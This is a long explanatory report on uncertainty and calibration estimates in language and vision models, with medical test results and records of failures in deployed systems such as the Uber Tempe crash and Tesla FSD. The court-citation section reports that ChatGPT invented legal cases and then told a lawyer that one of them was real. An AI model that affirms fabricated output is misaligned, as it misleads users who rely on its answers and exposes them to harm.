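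RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA, 62.1%, with an ECE of 0.03. On the other datasets its ECE was seven times as high, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, so the model ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. Model B in the first section has the same problem of poor calibration with intact ranking. Rescaling the confidence scores using some labelled questions from the new domain could correct much of it.

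Ranking generalized less well in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the model on mathematics. AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. When the researchers first trained the model briefly on example analyses and then applied RLCR, calibration on the other subjects improved, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

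The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. After training on HotpotQA, telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another test sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but were often higher on unfamiliar questions, meaning that the model was too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

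### Separate confidence for images and reasoning

A vision-language model can fail by misreading the image or by reasoning badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to state a visual confidence $v$ and a reasoning confidence $r$, and combines them with the harmonic mean, $2vr/(v+r)$. This gives the lower figure more influence than an ordinary average would, so 0.9 for the image and 0.3 for the reasoning combine to 0.45 instead of 0.6.

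The reward applies the Brier penalty to the combined figure. Visual confidence needs its own target, but the training data do not record whether the model read each image correctly. The researchers therefore use a substitute with two parts. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the model's description change, since a description that hardly depends on the image is probably a guess. They also measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The target is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

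Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 problems and tested it on 13 benchmarks. Its average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763 and accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%. Part of the fall in ECE comes from the higher accuracy. If the original model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 0.94, and the new accuracy alone would have cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 0.21. After training, ECE was 0.042 on one geometry benchmark but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions.

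The training target for the visual figure depends on how each description compares with others in the same batch, so about half the descriptions get a target above 0.5 even if the model misread most of the images. The figure is therefore not a probability in the usual sense.

### Whether confidence depends on the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confidence a model states after its reasoning depends on that reasoning. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and the version trained with VL-Calibration, replacing one part of the written response at a time and measuring how much the probabilities of the different confidence scores changed. The table shows how often the change was negligible, as a range over four mathematics benchmarks.

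| Part replaced | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

After calibration training, the model's confidence usually changed little when the researchers replaced the answer it was supposed to describe. The reasoning affected confidence more than the other two parts did, but training reduced its effect too.

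The researchers also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57.2% of the trained model's responses. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that contained it. Neither model's confidence consistently fell. In another test, they hid part of the response from the model when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the response, then rose when they hid all of it.

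Yang and colleagues turn this last test into a score, the average confidence with the response visible minus the average with it hidden. For the 4B model, the score fell from 0.043 to −0.012 after calibration training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score zero even if it used the reasoning. Reading the reasoning would raise its confidence in some answers and lower it in others, but its average confidence would equal its accuracy either way.

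A second score is more informative because it compares correct responses with versions that contain one deliberate error. The trained 4B model's confidence was only 0.053 higher on average for the correct versions, compared with 0.059 before training. Some of these errors leave the final answer correct, so a small difference is partly justified, but the difference should be large when the final answer is wrong.

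VL-Calibration's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so it must contain some information about whether an answer is right. The model may have learned which kinds of problem it usually gets wrong and may recognize them from the question and the image. That would help on familiar kinds of problem but would not reveal a mistake in a particular chain of reasoning.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

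In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns from this kind of training. They had ten small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The science and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets.

For each question, the researchers computed two quantities from the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gives to the $M$ options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, on any option:

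$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option on a four-option question and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. Such questions show whether a confidence estimate follows accuracy or consistency.

The researchers then added a small set of trainable parameters to each model, along with a linear probe on its final activations. They trained both to predict how accurately the original model would answer a question, before it answered. They tested these predictions on topics left out of training. The science test used computer science, history and philosophy, and the medical test included ophthalmology. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which is much closer to training topics such as easy addition and harder multiplication.

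Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on the test topics. The two figures use different measures of confidence, so the difference does not show how much training alone contributed.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe gave high predictions for many questions on which the model reliably chose the wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

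Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to check whether arithmetic is simply a subject in which models can judge themselves. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Those of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Similarity to the training questions therefore seems to matter more than the subject. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the distance from the nearest training questions grew. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the pattern.

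The link with consistency emerged early in training. Later, on science and medicine, the models learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly. This did not carry over to the test topics, because the models had in effect memorised which training questions they got wrong.

Consistency is easy to compute from the output layer, so a probe on the final activations might have derived it from that layer. The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The link with consistency remained, but the closer match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

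Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors on its own, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tracking consistency is still useful, as the correlation of 0.81 on unfamiliar medical topics shows, but for multiple-choice questions an engineer can calculate it from the option probabilities without any training. The study does not cover large models, open-ended answers or written reasoning, any of which might provide other signals.

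### Classifiers on internal activations

A classifier trained on a model's activations might detect errors that do not show up in its answers. Liang and colleagues compared how much information about correctness is available at different points in a model. They trained four classifiers, each using all the inputs of the previous one plus a new source. The first used the meanings of 20 sampled answers and a greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The table gives the AUROC of each classifier.

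| Information available | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | TriviaQA, post-trained Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA, post-trained Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, post-trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus activations between layers | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus the contribution of each component | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

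Most of the information was already in the sampled answers. On trivia questions, activations added 0.024 in the post-trained Qwen model and 0.004 in the base model. Post-training may therefore have left some information about errors inside the model that its token probabilities no longer reflect. A post-trained Llama model gained only 0.005 from activations on the same questions, so the effect may be specific to Qwen.

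The classifiers did worse as the model's confidence rose. Part of that decline may come from the test's measure, which falls automatically when errors become rarer. On open-ended questions, activations helped most with confident errors, which suggests that some of these errors produce different activations from right answers.

The comparison shows how much information is available, but it doesn't test whether a classifier trained on one subject works on another. Damani and colleagues tested this with a linear probe on the final activations of the model trained with the ordinary reward. The probe's ECE was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other sets, and its AUROC was close to chance on both. The separate classifier in their table above, a full language model trained to judge the answers, did better than the probe but also got worse on unfamiliar questions.

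### Unreported knowledge or a local signal

One reading of these experiments is that models contain usable information about their errors, but their stated confidence does not reflect it. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward fits this reading well. Its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, but its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on the other sets. The small vision-language model in the food experiment showed a similar gap. RLCR can train a model to include such information in its stated confidence, and the stable AUROC after HotpotQA training suggests that this can carry over to new subjects.

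The other interpretation is that training teaches a signal that works only on inputs similar to the training data. This describes both the accuracy predictions in Yax and colleagues' experiment and the numerical scale of RLCR's confidence, which became much less accurate on new subjects.

Each interpretation seems right about a different kind of error. When a model is uncertain between answers, it has an internal sign of that uncertainty on any subject, and training can help it report the sign. For errors the model makes confidently, most of the evidence for a usable warning sign comes from questions like those in the training data. None of these experiments tests trained confidence only on confident errors in a new subject, which would be the most direct test of whether such a warning sign can transfer.

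## Tests on medical questions and images

Much of the controlled testing of uncertainty estimates for safety-critical work uses medical questions and images. If a clinic has a doctor check the cases a model is unsure about, those cases must include most of the model's errors and be few enough for the doctor to check them all.

### A budget of 200 reviews

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, and the doctors have time to review 200. If they pick cases at random, they can expect to find 20 errors. The table shows how many more they find as AUROC rises. It assumes that the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and that doctors correct every error they review.

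| AUROC | Errors found in 200 reviews | Errors left in the other 800 | Error rate in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 70 | 9% |
| 0.72 | 45 | 55 | 7% |
| 0.87 | 70 | 30 | 4% |

If doctors review a fixed number of cases, only the ranking of cases by uncertainty affects which errors they find, but the clinic can use calibrated uncertainty estimates to estimate how many errors to expect among the 800 cases nobody checks.

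The share of images that may be rejected also has to suit the model's error rate. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, a confidence threshold of 0.8 rejected 442 of 2,303 images, or 19%. The model had misclassified 478 images, so even if every rejected image had been one of these, 36 errors would have remained among the accepted images.

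### Image questions

In the June 2026 preprint *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods for visual question answering (VQA) on 12 vision-language models. The test had 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of image, such as MRI scans and microscope slides of tissue. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 47%, so a reviewer who checked one case in five would have seen fewer than half of the errors.

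The probability of the answer letter usually gave the best ranking, and it was among the top methods for 11 of the 12 models. It did better than agreement between repeated answers, although agreement had done best on long scientific answers. The prompt may explain the difference, because it required the models to give the letter first, before writing any reasoning that would make one letter almost certain. Even so, this method's AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.72.

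For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, the quality of the uncertainty estimates closely followed accuracy. Both were highest on MRI, where the model answered 69% of questions correctly. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, it answered about a third correctly, and no method had an AUROC much above 0.6. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method, though each correlation rests on only eight types of image and a few were negative. This tendency is a problem for clinics, which most need warnings on the images where the model is least accurate.

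The two models built for medicine, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, were the worst calibrated overall. The calibration figures depend partly on how the researchers converted each method's scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 radiology questions 15 times and rejected the questions with high semantic entropy. The stricter of their two thresholds still accepts a question on which the model gives one answer nine times and another six times. With this threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 questions. GPT-4.1 kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The paper prints 63.8%, which does not match its own results for the two collections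 of questions or its stated gain of 13.5 points.)

Much of GPT-4o's gain came from dropping most of the questions about abnormalities. The larger collection has 125 questions on each of four topics: the kind of scan, the plane of the image, the organ shown and the abnormality. GPT-4o was right on 70% to 82% of questions about the first three but on only 14% of those about abnormalities. The filter removed 114 of the 125 abnormality questions. If GPT-4o's accuracy on each topic had stayed the same, the change in the mix of questions alone would have raised its overall accuracy from 59.0% to 72.6%. Its accuracy actually rose to 79.0%, so the change in mix accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

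Rejecting those questions was the right decision, but the system then mostly names organs and types of scan, which a radiologist can see at a glance. The filter also accepted 31 of GPT-4.1's answers about abnormalities, 28 of which were wrong.

A narrower task can give much better results. *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) tested a small model fine-tuned for medical images. On yes-or-no questions from two collections, the entropy of the model's answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.95.

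### When the right answer is missing

Exam questions always include the right answer, but a real case may not fit any of the options a model considers. Fazla and colleagues therefore changed their questions in two ways. They first added the option "None of the options is correct" while keeping the right answer, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. They then replaced the right answer with that option, making "none" correct, and accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points. Molmo-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 34% to under 2%.

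In most cases, uncertainty did not rise nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy when the right answer was removed. GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell by 12.3 points, but disagreement between its repeated answers rose by only 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding "none" beside the right answer had raised disagreement by 22.1 points, although accuracy fell by only 6.5. The extra option therefore made the model's answers vary more than removing the right answer did. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a partial exception, with disagreement rising by 11.3 points when accuracy fell by 15.6.

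Uncertainty on the original question helped predict which right answers would turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the answer letter predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was an extra option and 0.65 when that option replaced the right answer. A developer could use this to find fragile answers before release, though Fazla and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough for individual cases.

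Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues ran a similar test without images in *When Confidence Fails*, an August 2026 preprint. They gave five models 500 medical exam questions from MedMCQA and asked for an answer and a confidence figure. In one experiment they added warnings. The strongest said the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. In another experiment they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as correct.

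Each cell in the middle three columns gives accuracy followed by average stated confidence. The last column gives the share of all questions that got a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8.

| Model | Plain question | Strongest warning | Right option removed | Confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83%, 0.81 | 84%, 0.80 | 19%, 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 0.91 | 80%, 0.90 | 38%, 0.86 | 43% |
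| GPT-4o-mini | 71%, 0.90 | 68%, 0.86 | 37%, 0.87 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75%, 0.91 | 75%, 0.90 | 16%, 0.97 | about 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 50%, 0.99 | 50%, 0.97 | 24%, 1.00 | 76% |

The Llama figure is approximate because the paper reports 82.8% confident errors but only 79.8% errors of any kind.

A well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence the same under warnings that details might be missing, because the questions were complete and the models answered them about as accurately as before. Tahermazandarani and colleagues are therefore too harsh in treating the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The real fault in those columns is that four of the five models were overconfident with or without a warning.

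Removing the right option is a better test, and the models differ widely on it. GPT-5 rarely chose "insufficient information", but its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 100% for Mistral. A clinic that reviewed every answer at or below 0.8 would have caught about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and none of Mistral's. The paper does not report how many right answers to the unaltered questions would also have gone to review, but the number could be large for GPT-5, since its average confidence on them was 0.81.

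The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse. Each question still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer was no longer on the list. A model that could work out the answer therefore had some reason to avoid an option stating that nobody could determine it. The wording in the image test, "None of the options is correct", does not have this problem.

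### From exam questions to patients

Neither removal test leaves out any facts about the patient. In a clinic, blood test results may not be back yet or a patient may forget to mention a drug, and the safe response is often to ask for the missing fact. A test with a fixed list of answer options cannot measure whether a model would do this.

The image benchmark seems to contain some unanswerable questions by accident, though it has no separate set of them. Fazla and colleagues looked at replies that gave no usable answer and found that some questions did not match their images or options, while others were too ambiguous or had images too poor to interpret. Some models refused such questions, but the LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo models never refused any question. The researchers did not have clinicians check that every question could be answered. The data also lack patients' age, sex and ethnicity,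 so they cannot show whether the estimates work equally well for different groups.

Exam scores also count every error equally, but a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. A balanced test with 210 images of each type does not match the mix of cases in a hospital, so a clinic cannot use the test's error rates to plan how many reviews it will need.

The models are also fairly old, with the chat models dating from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the five that answered the MedMCQA questions. Its lower rate of confident errors suggests that newer models may do better, but one model's results on 500 questions are weak evidence.

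### Scans from other hospitals

Some of the best results come from specialised models that outline an organ on a scan, a task called segmentation. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of detecting failures in a model already in use at a cancer centre in Texas. They used 400 scans to set the thresholds, then tested the methods on 400 other scans from the centre's own database and 100 from 69 outside sites in seven countries. Three readers rated each outline, which counted as a failure if most of them thought it needed major editing.

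The model consists of five networks, and the most successful method measured how closely their outlines agreed. For each pair of outlines, it computed the share of their surfaces that lay within 2 millimetres of each other. The networks already produce these outlines in normal use, so the check adds little computation.

| | Failures caught, internal (of 13) | False alarms, internal | Failures caught, outside (of 5) | False alarms, outside |
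|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 7 | 20% | 2 | 48% |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 2 | 4% | 1 | 17% |
| Agreement between outlines | 13 | 12% | 5 | 23% |

On the outside scans, the agreement method would have sent about 27 of 100 to a reader to catch the five failures. Many clinics could handle that workload, but the false-alarm rate was nearly double that at the hospital where the researchers set the threshold. For this reason, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of models for Alzheimer's disease, warns against assuming one threshold will work everywhere.

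The method caught all 18 failures, but 18 is too few to be conclusive. A method that catches 85% of failures in the long run would catch all 18 about one time in 20. The study is also a preprint, and livers are larger and easier to find than tumours.

Other segmentation studies also found that higher uncertainty went with more errors. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* used Monte Carlo dropout on MRI scans from an external test set and divided the pixels into three groups by uncertainty. The error rate was 2.1% in the least uncertain group, 8.7% in the middle group and 18.4% in the most uncertain group. If the groups are equal in size, the most uncertain one contains 63% of the errors. *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation* found that low uncertainty mostly went with accurate outlines in four sets of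 CT scans from several scanner makers.

These methods may suit segmentation better than diagnosis because segmenting a scan involves many small predictions, so the networks' outputs can differ in many places when an outline is bad. With only one prediction per diagnosis, all the networks can give the same wrong answer.

Detecting the wrong kind of image is easier still. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a generative model on X-rays taken from the front and used it to detect those taken from the side, with 97.5% accuracy. This method would catch a misfiled image before a diagnostic model processes it, but not a wrong diagnosis on an image of the right kind.

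The problem also arises in pathology, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *The accuracy–utility gap* warns that a model may give confident predictions on slides prepared in ways that were absent from its training data. The paper recommends testing models at other sites before use, so that hospitals can recalibrate them or restrict where they are used.

### Mammograms that AI reads alone

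The largest of these tests used 41,469 past exams from breast cancer screening in the Netherlands, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested letting an AI system decide alone when it was certain and having two radiologists read the rest, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

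The AI system's predictions were certain for 38% of exams. Radiologists would still have read the other 62%, far more than the budget of 200 in 1,000 would allow, but this is less work than reading every exam, as they do now. The arrangement would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 under standard reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for more tests, compared with 23.9.

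Cancer was about as common among the certain exams as among the uncertain ones, so the uncertainty estimate did more than pick out healthy women. The AI system separated cancers from healthy cases with an area under the curve of 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. On the certain exams, it detected 85.4% of cancers, while the two radiologists detected 88.9%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would have benefited less from the faster route but would have kept their two human readers.

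These results come from one screening programme in Utrecht and from exams taken between 2003 and 2018. The researchers tested the arrangement on old records, so it did not affect any woman's care. Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure how much reading time it would save. She also notes that AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, while most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having radiologists check those recalls as well might make the arrangement more acceptable, but it would save less time.

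## Failures recorded in deployed systems

When deployed software fails, accident investigators and courts sometimes establish what it did and what warning people had. Their records show three kinds of failure: the system had no estimate of its own reliability, its estimate was wrong, or it produced a correct signal that a person or another part of the system did not act on. The first requires building an estimate, the second improving it, and the third changing what happens after the signal.

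### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

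The software labeled moving objects as vehicle, pedestrian or bicyclist, and anything unknown as "other". Radar detected Herzberg first, and the later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
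| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The label "pedestrian" never appears. NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

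The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. Each time it relabelled the pedestrian, it had only one position for her and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the label's goal was wrong. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would follow that lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, although she was walking across the road in front of it.

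A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would still have left the car enough room to stop. The software limited its own braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. The recorded speeds put it about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds, when the software changed the label to "bicycle" and the predicted path to "standing still". At 1.5 seconds, the car had about 28 metres left and could no longer stop in time.

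### Three failures in six seconds

All three failures occurred in this crash. Most basically, the software had no usable estimate of its uncertainty about the object. The NTSB's timeline gives one label and one path at a time, with no confidence for either. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, like a language model's different answers to the same question, but the software neither slowed down nor alerted the employee in response. The crash data don't show how well the label changes would have worked as a warning. If labels also change constantly for parked cars and bushes, an alarm based on those changes would go off all the time.

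Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software wrongly placed Herzberg outside the car's path in every prediction. Even then, it planned to steer around her.

The software finally determined, correctly, that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design prevented the car from responding in time. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so it made the software hold off braking for one second in any emergency while the software checked the hazard or the employee took over. The employee got no alert when this delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber's design did not allow maximum braking merely to soften an impact, so in that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39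 mph.

The delay, like the accept-or-check threshold in the first section, reflected a choice about how much each kind of error matters. Uber gave a lot of weight to avoiding false alarms because it relied on the employee to handle true ones. That employee had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. The NTSB names her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and says that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacency in the people supervising its cars.

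An earlier alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software alerted the employee that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had alerted her 5.2 seconds before the crash, when the label first changed, and she had responded as quickly, she would have had about two seconds left, which is enough time to brake or swerve. However, a single response is weak evidence of how she would have reacted to a different alert.

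### The second system that Uber switched off

Uber's software turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes whenever it was driving the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Turning off the Volvo's system also removed an independent check, similar to the one that comparing answers from different models can provide.

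Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk to see how its system would have responded. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results favour Volvo's own product and assume ideal sensors. The car was also moving at about 43.5 mph when the brakes would have engaged, and Volvo's pedestrian detection works only up to 43 mph.

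After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it cannot prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while Uber's software drives. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation, because engineers who already know how a crash happened can fix its particular causes.

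### Tesla's check on its own cameras

The largest current investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which, unlike Uber's prototype, is sold to the public. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. It relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view. This software provides a kind of uncertainty estimate, since it is meant to alert the driver when the images are too poor to rely on.

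The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, it had listed nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view. In others, it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also reports further crashes identified from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

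On the same day, the investigation moved to its second phase, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla had begun developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says its concern extends to the updated version, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

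These crashes mostly involve a wrong estimate, because the system's detector either missed the poor view or recognised it too late. NHTSA is also looking into how drivers received the warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. Even when it is correct, a silent yellow alert is easier to miss than a red one with a sound. Nothing published so far shows that this change contributed to any of the nine crashes, though NHTSA says their drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

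The letter also lists public statements that might have encouraged drivers to disregard such an alert. When someone wrote on X that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions."

### The numbers the regulator wants

Some of the letter's 24 requests are for the figures needed to judge any uncertainty estimate. NHTSA asks for the confidence value at which each alert appears and for the number of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and whether those changes led to more missed cases.

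The false alarms matter because dangerous moments are rare. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector alerts in 90% of dangerous minutes and 1% of safe ones. In a million minutes, it would give 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, or about 111 false alerts for each true one. Drivers might soon ignore the alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms and make each alert more credible, but the detector would miss more of the 100 dangerous minutes.

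Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA's information request were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the alert thresholds and on the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The counts of true and false alarms were still due in August.

The investigation was still under way in mid-October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users. The company claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Even if independent tests confirmed that figure, it would measure how well the car drives, not whether it warns the driver about the mistakes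 it still makes.

### Invented cases in court

The best-documented failures of deployed language models are court filings that cite nonexistent decisions. The first widely known example came in Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two of the claimant's lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One would expect a model that guesses when it lacks a fact to invent cases like these.

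ChatGPT gave the lawyers citations without any measure of confidence. When one of them asked it whether a particular case was real, it answered that it was. This made matters worse, because he now had a wrong estimate instead of none. The check was also weak because it relied on the same model that had produced the error.

People correctly warned that there was a problem with the cases. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find them, and the judge, Castel, ordered the claimant's side to produce copies. The claimant's two lawyers kept the citations and filed more text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel's opinion says he penalized them partly because they stood by the cases after these warnings.

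Better confidence estimates might not have changed much here, because looking up a case takes minutes and citing a false one can have serious consequences for a lawyer. Under the accept-or-check rule, only a confidence very close to 1 would justify skipping the search, and few of the estimates in the earlier experiments are reliable in that range.

### Missing denominators

Records like these rarely show how often warnings fail. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could mean that the detector nearly always works or that drivers seldom use FSD in fog. The count is also probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but that total would not show how many of the miles were driven in glare,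 fog or dust. Counts of invented citations have the same problem, since a citation enters the record only if an opponent or a judge looks it up.

Failures that people caught in time are even harder to count. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, and the company's records list 37 other crashes and incidents across its test sites over 18 months. In most of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The list does not show how often the software mislabelled a pedestrian who then got out of the way, or how often an employee braked in time. Uber asked its employees to record such interventions on a tablet, so a company may hold much better evidence of near misses than accident reports contain.

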